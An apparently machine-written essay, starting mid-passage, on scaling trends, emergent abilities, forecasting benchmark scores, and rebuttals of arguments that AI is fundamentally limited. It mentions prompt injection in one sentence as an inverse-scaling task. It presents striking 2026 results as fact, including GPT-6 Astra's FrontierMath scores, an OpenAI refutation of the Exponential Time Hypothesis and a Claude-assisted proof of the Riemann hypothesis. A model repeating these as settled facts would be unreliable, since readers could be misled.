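The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while exact accuracy stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A small test exaggerates the effect, because on 100 questions the model in the first column would score exactly zero about nine times out of ten.

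Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed jumps in performance appeared under two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability.

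This explains many jumps but doesn't make them unimportant. Someone who needs the exact product of two numbers can't use an answer with only nine of its ten digits correct, so exact accuracy may be the right thing to measure. A smoother metric helps mainly with forecasting, and only if the forecaster picks it in advance.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random seed fall into two groups, one that learns the task and one that doesn't, so the failures are a matter of learnability. The share of successful runs can rise gradually with size, but someone who trains a single model at each size will see a jump, and the size at which it appears will depend partly on luck. Much the same happened with the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained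 on sparse parity, where at most one run in 25 succeeded at the larger sizes.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize, researchers submitted tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested still larger models on 11 of these tasks. On six of them, performance fell with size at first and then recovered. Putting one worked example in the prompt made every remaining decline level off or reverse.

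One likely cause is a distractor, an easier task that resembles the real one. A medium-sized model may be just good enough to do the easier task, whereas a large one does the real one. The contest's own report, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), describes this explanation as consistent with the recoveries. It also reports that models improved with size and then got worse on a task about prompt injection, in which text that the model should only process contains instructions. A trend in either direction may therefore not continue in larger models.

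### Forecasting task scores

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores depend on loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated too much or had no visible trend.

Minor choices could change the pattern. On a test of common-sense questions, one team's models improved steadily while the performance of another's rose and fell. Both teams had trained on some of the same data, but they had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On a reading test, measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed the apparent ranking of the training data. In one case the lack of a trend meant very little, because the models' losses were too close together to reveal one.

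An average loss also discards information, since two models with the same average may be good at predicting different tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a small network to forecast task scores from the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, it beat the usual curves by 44% on average. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that earlier forecasting methods had not been tested on hard reasoning tasks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that training after pretraining can change task scores considerably, which a curve based on pretraining compute leaves out.

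Forecasts can still be accurate under controlled conditions. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to small models, then trained a model with eight times the compute of the largest of them. They predicted that it would score 0.384 on CORE, which combines many language tasks, and it scored 0.387. Combining many tasks probably helped, because irregularities in individual tasks partly cancel out.

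### What a plateau can show

A plateau in scores applies only to the recipe and range that were measured. The Chinchilla formula predicts a plateau if only the model grows. With the original unrounded constants, it gives a loss of 1.91 for even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens, as Gopher was. Chinchilla nearly matches this, at 1.92, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more data. Someone who had varied only the number of parameters could easily have mistaken a shortage of data for a limit of transformers.

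Chen and colleagues documented an actual case and a way to overcome it. They trained models of different sizes on the same 100 million tokens, repeated ten times. As model size increased, the loss fell and then rose because the larger models overfitted the small dataset. The usual remedy is weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero during training. Even when the team retuned weight decay for each model size, adding parameters lowered the loss only to 3.40.

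The team then kept the number of parameters fixed and ran the middle layers several times in each pass, as in a looped transformer. This reached the same loss with 2.2 times less compute. With more repetitions, the loss reached a lower minimum and started rising later. Giving each repetition its own parameters removed the benefit, even though such a network could compute everything the looped one can if its repetitions had equal parameters. The first plateau therefore came from overfitting, not from a lack of expressivity.

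The gains from running a trained model repeatedly can also level off. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5 solved 46% of a set of hard mathematics problems at least once in 32 runs. Only one of those problems had not already been solved by another model. But ChatGPT Agent, the only model in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had. Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, sensibly limited the claim in its title to "today's models".

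### FrontierMath Tier 4

Scores on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, show how quickly such limits can become outdated. The first and last scores in this table come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

| Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% |

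In July 2025, the best available model failed on about 95% of these problems. A prediction that models would keep failing at them proved wrong within 14 months.

The scores are not strictly comparable because the problem set changed. Tier 4 had 48 problems at first, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records errors in two of them that had affected earlier scores. According to systems-analysis.ru, a revised version from June 2026 has 43 problems, two of them public. If the main score covers the 41 private problems, GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 solved. But corrections to a few problems cannot explain a rise of more than 90 points.

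The models may also have memorized answers, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% of those it had. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what memorization would produce. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, and that OpenAI had not seen five of them.

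Outsiders know little about what changed between these models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without saying whether the architecture, size or data changed. The trend refutes broad predictions about what AI can do on such problems, but it cannot show which change mattered. The way people run a model also has a large effect on its performance. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one surrounding program and 99.9% with another that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

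Epoch AI has since moved on to unsolved problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them (3%).

### Comparing architectures by their curves

Scaling curves come closest to supporting a claim about an architecture when researchers fit a separate curve to each of several designs. If a coefficient such as B is lower for one design, its advantage stays roughly constant as models grow, but if its exponent is larger, the advantage keeps growing.

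*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a transformer, a linear recurrent network and a hybrid of the two. The recurrent network reads text in order and has a fixed-size memory. In the hybrid, every fourth layer uses attention and the rest are recurrent. The paper proves that the hybrid can follow a series of swaps between pointers and then look up the item that one of them points to. A transformer cannot do this at every length if TC0 and NC1 differ, and the recurrent network's memory is too small for long lists. In training experiments on this task, only the hybrid stayed near 100% accuracy as the inputs grew.

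The team then trained each design on ordinary text, at seven sizes up to about a billion parameters. The designs' exponents were statistically indistinguishable. With both exponents fixed at 0.22 for every design, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. Because the data term is B/D^0.22, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to make that term equally small. The hybrid's advantage in total loss is less certain. At 10²² operations, its predicted loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the 95% interval runs from 0.06 higher to 0.14 lower.

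*Olmo Hybrid* proposes an explanation of this result based on expressivity. It assumes that predicting text requires many separate skills, some much rarer than others, and that each architecture can express only some of them. Under these assumptions, a more expressive design has a better coefficient but the same exponent. The measurements support this only weakly, because the comparison of B assumed equal exponents. The assumptions also imply that any skill an architecture can only approximate raises its floor E, but the measured differences in E were inconclusive. Nobody has shown that the hybrid predicts text better because it can track pointers.

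Chen and colleagues did find differences in the exponent. They compared how much compute a standard transformer and a modified one need to reach the same loss. The first modification rescales the vectors between blocks of layers and adds the output of the early layers back in, without extra parameters. The standard transformer needed 1.12 times as much compute as this version at 10¹⁸ operations and 1.25 times as much at 10²⁰. The second modification also adds depth and grows the model partway through training by copying its middle layers. For this version, the ratio rose from 1.30 to 1.55.

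But growing a model is a training procedure. A network that has all its layers from the start can have exactly the same parameters as one that grew, so the two belong to the same architecture class. Tuning also affects the results. When the team trained the first modified design with the standard transformer's settings, the design's advantage in the exponent disappeared. Using the same settings for every design can therefore hide a real difference or produce a false one.

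Exponents also depend on the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on text from progressively simpler language models, ending with one that predicts each token from only the previous one. The exponents changed steadily as the text got simpler. The training objective may matter less, since *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports similar exponents for models that fill in blanks and models that generate text from left to right.

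A design with a smaller exponent needs more compute to reach a given loss, but it can still reach any loss above its floor. Chen and colleagues project that at 10²⁵ operations, about the scale of a modern training run, a standard transformer would need 2.7 times as much compute as their best design. That is a strong reason to prefer the new design, but with the extra compute the standard transformer would reach the same loss.

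## Well-known arguments about the limits of AI and what each supports

Many public arguments that AI cannot do something start from a correct theorem or a fair test. They go wrong when someone presents a limit on all computers as specific to language models, or one model's failure as a limit of its architecture.

### Hallucination is inevitable

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were true. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a theorem to argue that no language model can avoid this. They represent the truth as a function f that gives one correct output for every input string. They count any program that always returns an output as a language model. Such a model hallucinates with respect to f if it still gets some string wrong no matter how many examples it is trained on.

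The proof uses diagonalization, a method from set theory. List all the input strings as s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, and list the models, at every stage of their training, as h_0, h_1, h_2 and so on. Then choose f(s_0) to differ from the output of h_0, f(s_1) to differ from the output of h_1, and continue down the diagonal:

| | s_0 | s_1 | s_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h_0 | **yes** | no | no |
| h_1 | yes | **yes** | no |
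| h_2 | no | no | **no** |
| f | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one string. If we choose f(s_1) to differ from the outputs of both h_0 and h_1, f(s_2) to differ from those of h_0, h_1 and h_2, and so on, each model is wrong on infinitely many strings.

The theorem is correct, and it shows that no training procedure can learn every computable function exactly from examples. It isn't specific to language models, since it also covers calculators, databases and, if brains are computers, people. Xu and colleagues construct f to contradict the models, and nothing in the proof connects this f to the questions people ask. They argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but failing on an artificial f doesn't imply failing on questions about, for example, the capitals of Europe.

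*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and calls hallucination "an inevitable feature of any learning system operating over open-ended domains". Its proof also has a gap. There are only countably many computable models, and the proof assumes that a program can therefore list them all. If every computable function counted as a model, f, which the paper says is computable, would be on the list and would have to differ from itself. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by considering either sets of models that a program can list or one model at a time.

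A model can make infinitely many errors and still have a tiny error rate. Some maximum length covers 99.9% of what people type. A lookup table that is right up to that length and wrong on everything longer makes infinitely many errors but fails only 0.1% of the time. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which a single choice of acceptable answers makes every model fail, but it also concludes that good enough training data can make hallucinations as rare as one likes.

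Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain hallucinations on problems that a model has the computing power to solve, which are the ones people mostly complain about. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, explains these better with a statistical argument about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text concern birthdays that appear there only once, then by a standard estimate about a fifth of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, which here means producing each kind of statement about as often as real text does. About a fifth of the birthday statements a calibrated model produces will therefore also be new, and nearly all of these will be false because the model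 can only guess among 365 dates.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to other errors by comparing writing with classification. If a model can't distinguish true statements from plausible false ones, it will also write false ones. Its error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when classifying an equal mix of true and false statements.

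They also blame the way benchmarks score answers. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than admitting uncertainty earns. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

The statistical argument supports a claim about training. It applies to any architecture, but only to base models, meaning models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise said "I don't know". Xu and colleagues also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition counts "I don't know" as an error whenever f gives some other output.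 They also exclude models that get information about f from outside sources, such as a database.

Someone who thinks hallucination is inevitable can fairly reply that a system this cautious would be of little use. No learner can know a fact that is missing from its data and follows no pattern, so it must look the fact up, decline to answer or risk an error. Developers can choose among these options through training and tools, so the theorems don't determine how often a deployed model hallucinates.

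### Errors accumulate

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2023 that models that write one token at a time are bound to fail on long answers. His argument assumes that each token independently has a probability e of introducing an error that the model never corrects. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

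The same arithmetic applies to longer steps, such as moves in a puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. If a model gets each one right 99.99% of the time, its chance of a perfect solution depends on how people use it:

| Method | All 32,767 steps right |
|---|---|
| One try per step | 4% |
| Majority of three independent tries | 99.9% |
| Majority of three, if a tenth of the errors recur on every try | 72% |
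| Majority of three, if all the errors recur on every try | 4% |

Voting reduces the error rate per step from 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100 million, because at least two of the three tries have to be wrong on the same step. It removes only errors that vary from one try to the next, so a move that the model always gets wrong remains wrong. The system that solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error in over a million moves used a similar voting scheme, and its errors were evidently independent enough for voting to correct them.

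A model can also correct itself. Suppose it makes an error with probability 0.0001 at each step, and at each later step has a 10% chance of noticing and repairing it. The share of time it has an unrepaired error then levels off at 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.1), or about 0.1%. Self-correction helps when a model reasons in a draft before it answers, but not when the scorer rejects a solution for a single wrong move, as in the Apple study's puzzles.

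Even without voting or repair, the formula sets no fixed maximum length. With e = 0.0001, the chance of success falls to one half after about 6,900 steps. If training reduces e by a factor of ten, this rises to about 69,000 steps. LeCun's formula supports a claim about a system that has a constant error rate and never checks its work. It doesn't show that every model writing token by token must fail at long tasks.

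The best defence of LeCun's position is that real errors may be worse than the formula assumes. After a mistake, the text may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes another mistake more likely. A model that checks its own work may repeat the same misunderstanding, and many tasks have no reliable outside test. These are good reasons to measure how errors depend on one another, though this may differ from task to task.

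### Fixed computation per token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that a language model can't carry out a task that requires more computation than the model performs. They start from the sound premise that a single pass performs the same number of operations on any input of a given length, however hard the question is. They measured 109,243,372,873 operations for any 17-token input to Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta.

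They estimate that a pass takes about N²d operations, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is the length of the vectors. For this model and 17 tokens, that is fewer than a million. Nearly all the other operations are multiplications by the parameters, so N²d is a poor estimate for short prompts. Their theorem is that a model, or an agent based on one, will unavoidably hallucinate on a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N.

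The proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It shows that computers can solve some yes-or-no problems in about N³ steps but not in about N². A transformer of fixed size therefore can't solve these problems in a single pass at every input length. This is a valid limit on expressivity, and unlike the result about composing permutations, it needs no conjecture. However, the theorem doesn't show that any particular task with a slow known method belongs to this group, and the paper's own examples do not:

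- Matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices, but a prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n² tokens. With n = 100, the method takes a million multiplications, whereas N² is already 400 million. Faster methods have also existed since 1969.
- Counting strings. Sikka and Sikka say that a model can't work out how many strings of k tokens are possible, because listing them all takes too long. But the answer is simply nᵏ for a set of n tokens, and finding it doesn't require a list.
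- The travelling salesperson. To check that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, they count about 10¹⁷ possible routes. An exact method from the 1960s needs only about n² × 2ⁿ operations, or 420 million, far fewer than the 109 billion they measured for a 17-token prompt.

These calculations show only that the number of operations doesn't rule out a transformer doing the tasks in one pass. The transformer would also need enough layers and suitable parameters.

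Sikka and Sikka also claim that one agent can't check another's work on hard tasks, because checking takes at least as much computation as the task. This is often false. To check a claimed product AB = C of n × n matrices, an agent can pick a random vector x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx, which takes about 3n² multiplications. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so 20 independent tests miss it less than once in a million times. Similarly, a computer can check each step of a Lean proof that took people or models a long time to find.

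The larger problem is that the argument extends a limit on a single pass to agents and reasoning models. A model runs another pass for each token it writes, so its total computation grows with the length of its reasoning. Sikka and Sikka reply that each pass still has the same limited complexity, and that practical token limits are too small for many hard tasks. The first reply doesn't help, because Merrill and Sabharwal proved that idealized transformers with polynomially many steps can solve every problem in P. The second is fair, but users can change a token limit without changing the architecture. Sikka and Sikka also concede that several language models working together can do more than one alone, and calling one model several times adds computation in the same way.

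### Human-like AI cannot feasibly be learned

The most ambitious of these arguments comes from cognitive science. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Ingenia gets perfect data and may use any learning method, present or future. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour that a person might show in it. Let B be the set of all behaviours and B_s the set of human-like ones in situation s. Ingenia needs to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, with

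Pr[ A(s) is in B_s ] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where n is the length of the situation's description. The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The second can be very small, such as 1/n², and Ingenia has to succeed only some of the time. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like in every situation, a program that is right slightly more than 1% of the time is enough.

The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved NP-hard in 2022. Given a source of labelled bit strings, one must decide whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A fast learner for Ingenia's problem would make this easy, because one could train it on some of the strings and test the result on new ones. Accuracy clearly above 50% would mean that a short program predicts every label. Ingenia's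 problem is therefore intractable too, a result van Rooij and colleagues call the Ingenia Theorem.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof requires a learner that works on every distribution from which a fast program can draw samples, but Ingenia needs one that works only on the distribution of human behaviour. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would apply unchanged to recognizing the images in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would also apply to telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

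The theorem thus supports the worst-case claim that no efficient learner succeeds on every distribution if NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms. Kearns and Valiant's result about threshold circuits is similar. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the theorem doesn't identify which distributions are hard. NP-hardness also doesn't establish that the "astronomical" resources the paper predicts are necessary. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied exponential time for many NP-hard problems, but OpenAI's computer-checked proof of October 2026 refuted it.

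van Rooij and colleagues believe that their result underestimates the real difficulty, since they give Ingenia perfect data and set a very low standard. Guerzhoy replies that they made the problem easier in these respects but harder in another, by including every distribution, so the result isn't a lower bound on the real problem.

A better defence would be that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm, so records of human behaviour might include functions that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the data include the person's written working, and that without it the task may be impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key.

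Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing AI systems necessarily fail to meet this low standard. But writing is human behaviour, and language models predict the next token of human text far better than chance. Chinchilla's predicted loss, for example, is equivalent to narrowing tens of thousands of possible tokens to about seven. This shows that human behaviour isn't one of the distributions on which efficient learners can do no better than chance, though it doesn't show that the models think like people.

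Guerzhoy does not claim that human-like AI can be learned, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. Computable, a Dutch-language trade publication, went further than the theorem, reporting that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AI through machine learning. A Radboud University release about a later paper by van Rooij and Guest similarly states that research based on AI models will never adequately replace understanding and replicating human thought.

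### Tasks that AI will "never" solve

In July 2026, a Russian news site reported that scientists had found proof that AI will never solve some tasks (Antipov, 2026, *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?*, "Does AI really have no limits?"). The source is *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2026), a paper about learning how physical systems change over time.

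Suppose a system in state x moves to state F(x) at the next step. The Koopman operator K turns any measurement g of the system into its value one step later:

[Kg](x) = g(F(x))

The operator's spectrum, a set of complex numbers, describes the system's cycles and its rates of growth and decay. In monthly data on Arctic sea ice, the yearly cycle appears as e^(πi/6), whose twelfth power is 1.

Colbrook and colleagues prove that for certain classes of systems, no algorithm's estimates converge to the correct spectrum for every system in the class, even with unlimited data. One of these classes consists of continuous, reversible maps of a disk that preserve volume. Averages over time can settle arbitrarily slowly in such systems, so no algorithm can determine when it has enough data. For any randomized algorithm, there are systems for which its estimates have at most a 50% chance of ever converging.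 This is a worst-case probability of convergence, not a level of accuracy, although Antipov describes it as accuracy no better than random choice.

This learnability claim applies to every algorithm, not just transformers. It also depends on how little information the algorithm is given in advance. If the system preserves volume and the algorithm is given the smoothness of F, an algorithm in the same paper converges and provides error bounds. In tests, a related method forecast sea ice two to six months ahead more accurately than IceNet, a neural network with 44 million parameters. The method's model had at most about 260,000 parameters and trained in less than a second on a laptop.

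A University of Cambridge press release describes the result more broadly, as problems that "even the most powerful AI cannot reliably solve". It also suggests that the same instability may explain why chatbots drift from the facts in long answers. The paper offers this only as a possibility, based on the similarity between a sentence and the path of a changing system. Despite the headline, Antipov correctly notes that the work does not prove that this mechanism causes chatbots to hallucinate.

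### Models can only recombine text

In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together pieces of text from their training data. People often conclude that such models can't discover anything new. But in one sense every text is a recombination, since even a new proof uses old symbols and mostly old ideas. The claim that models recombine text is interesting only if it predicts a failure, for example that a model can't solve a problem unless its training data contain a very similar solution.

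*Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, published in Quanta Magazine in January 2025, presents good evidence that models of the time had trouble with unfamiliar problems. Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-4 on logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house. It solved all the puzzles with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each. The team also trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication examples, including pairs of three-digit numbers and two-digit numbers times four-digit ones. The model then multiplied four-digit numbers by three-digit ones correctly 2% of the time.

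The article then says that transformers have hard mathematical bounds on "such problems", referring to theorems by Binghui Peng and colleagues. But the first theorem covers only one-layer transformers, and the later one applies to models with dozens of layers only if the prompt is astronomically long. A puzzle with five houses takes a few hundred tokens. So neither theorem can explain GPT-4's scores, and the scores provide no evidence for the theorems, which rest on mathematical proof.

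The article also contains evidence against combining the two. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits. With information about each digit's position, the networks got 98% of 100-digit sums right, compared with 3% without it. This small change in how the networks represent their input fixed most of the failure. Haotian Ye, who helped prove that a chain of thought makes transformers more powerful, cautions in the article that such theory doesn't determine what trained models achieve. Similarly, after the multiplication failures, two-layer transformers learned four-digit multiplication with a different training signal.

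An article in Quanta Magazine concludes that giving models a chain of thought "simply extends their ability to do more sophisticated pattern matching". None of the theorems define pattern matching or distinguish it from reasoning. The article is right that every system has some composition task that is too large for it, but this is true of every computer with limited memory and time.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is much stronger evidence about recombination. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, 2026, after finding it with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge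 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Claude's training data could not have included a proof, because none existed. One such success refutes the claim that models trained on text can't contribute to solving a problem whose solution isn't in that text. It also shows how a checker can stop errors from accumulating. If each of 17 million lines had a 99.99% chance of being right and nobody corrected the errors, the chance of a perfect proof would be about 1 in 10⁷³⁸.

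Several narrower claims are still defensible. Claude worked with an expert and a proof checker, so their joint success doesn't show what the model could have done alone. Developers also train such models by reinforcement learning, so a defender of the recombination argument can still maintain that predicting text is not enough by itself. A single success doesn't show how often such models succeed. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 open conjectures that Epoch AI gave it.

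In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict moves in chess games between players rated at most 1,000. When it nearly always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at a rating of about 1,500. The researchers explain this as a kind of majority vote, because different players make different mistakes and these partly cancel out. The result is compatible with the recombination argument if new combinations can be better than anything in the data, but then the argument no longer implies that models can't exceed the people they learn from.

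A defender can also reply that the Riemann proof combines known techniques in a new way. That may be true, but the same could be said of many human proofs. Dziri's results support a more testable claim, that models are less reliable on problems further from their training data. Experimenters would have to retest this on each new model and define "further" before seeing the results.

The table sets out what the evidence for each argument supports and what people often conclude from it.

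| Argument | Evidence | Claim supported | Claim often drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination is inevitable (diagonalization) | Theorem about all computable systems | Any computer: no program can learn every computable function | Language models will always invent facts |
| Hallucination is inevitable (statistics) | Theorems about pretrained models | Learnability: pretraining alone causes errors on patternless facts | No further training or tool can prevent them |
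| Errors accumulate | Arithmetic with constant, independent errors | System: long tasks fail without checks or repair | Models that write token by token cannot do long tasks |
| Computation per token is fixed | Time-hierarchy theorem | Expressivity: a single pass cannot solve some problems at every length | Agents can neither do nor check hard tasks |
| Human-like AI cannot be learned | NP-hardness over all distributions that are easy to sample | Learnability: no efficient learner succeeds on all of them, if NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms | Machine learning cannot produce human-level AI |
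| AI will never solve some tasks | Theorem about Koopman spectra | Learnability: no algorithm succeeds on every system in certain classes | Chatbots have the same proven limit |
| Models can only recombine text | Tests on puzzles and multiplication | Trained model: those models did badly on unfamiliar or larger problems | No model can find anything new |
| Transformers cannot compose facts | The same tests, plus theorems about composition | Expressivity: a single pass fails on long enough inputs | The theorems explain the test failures |
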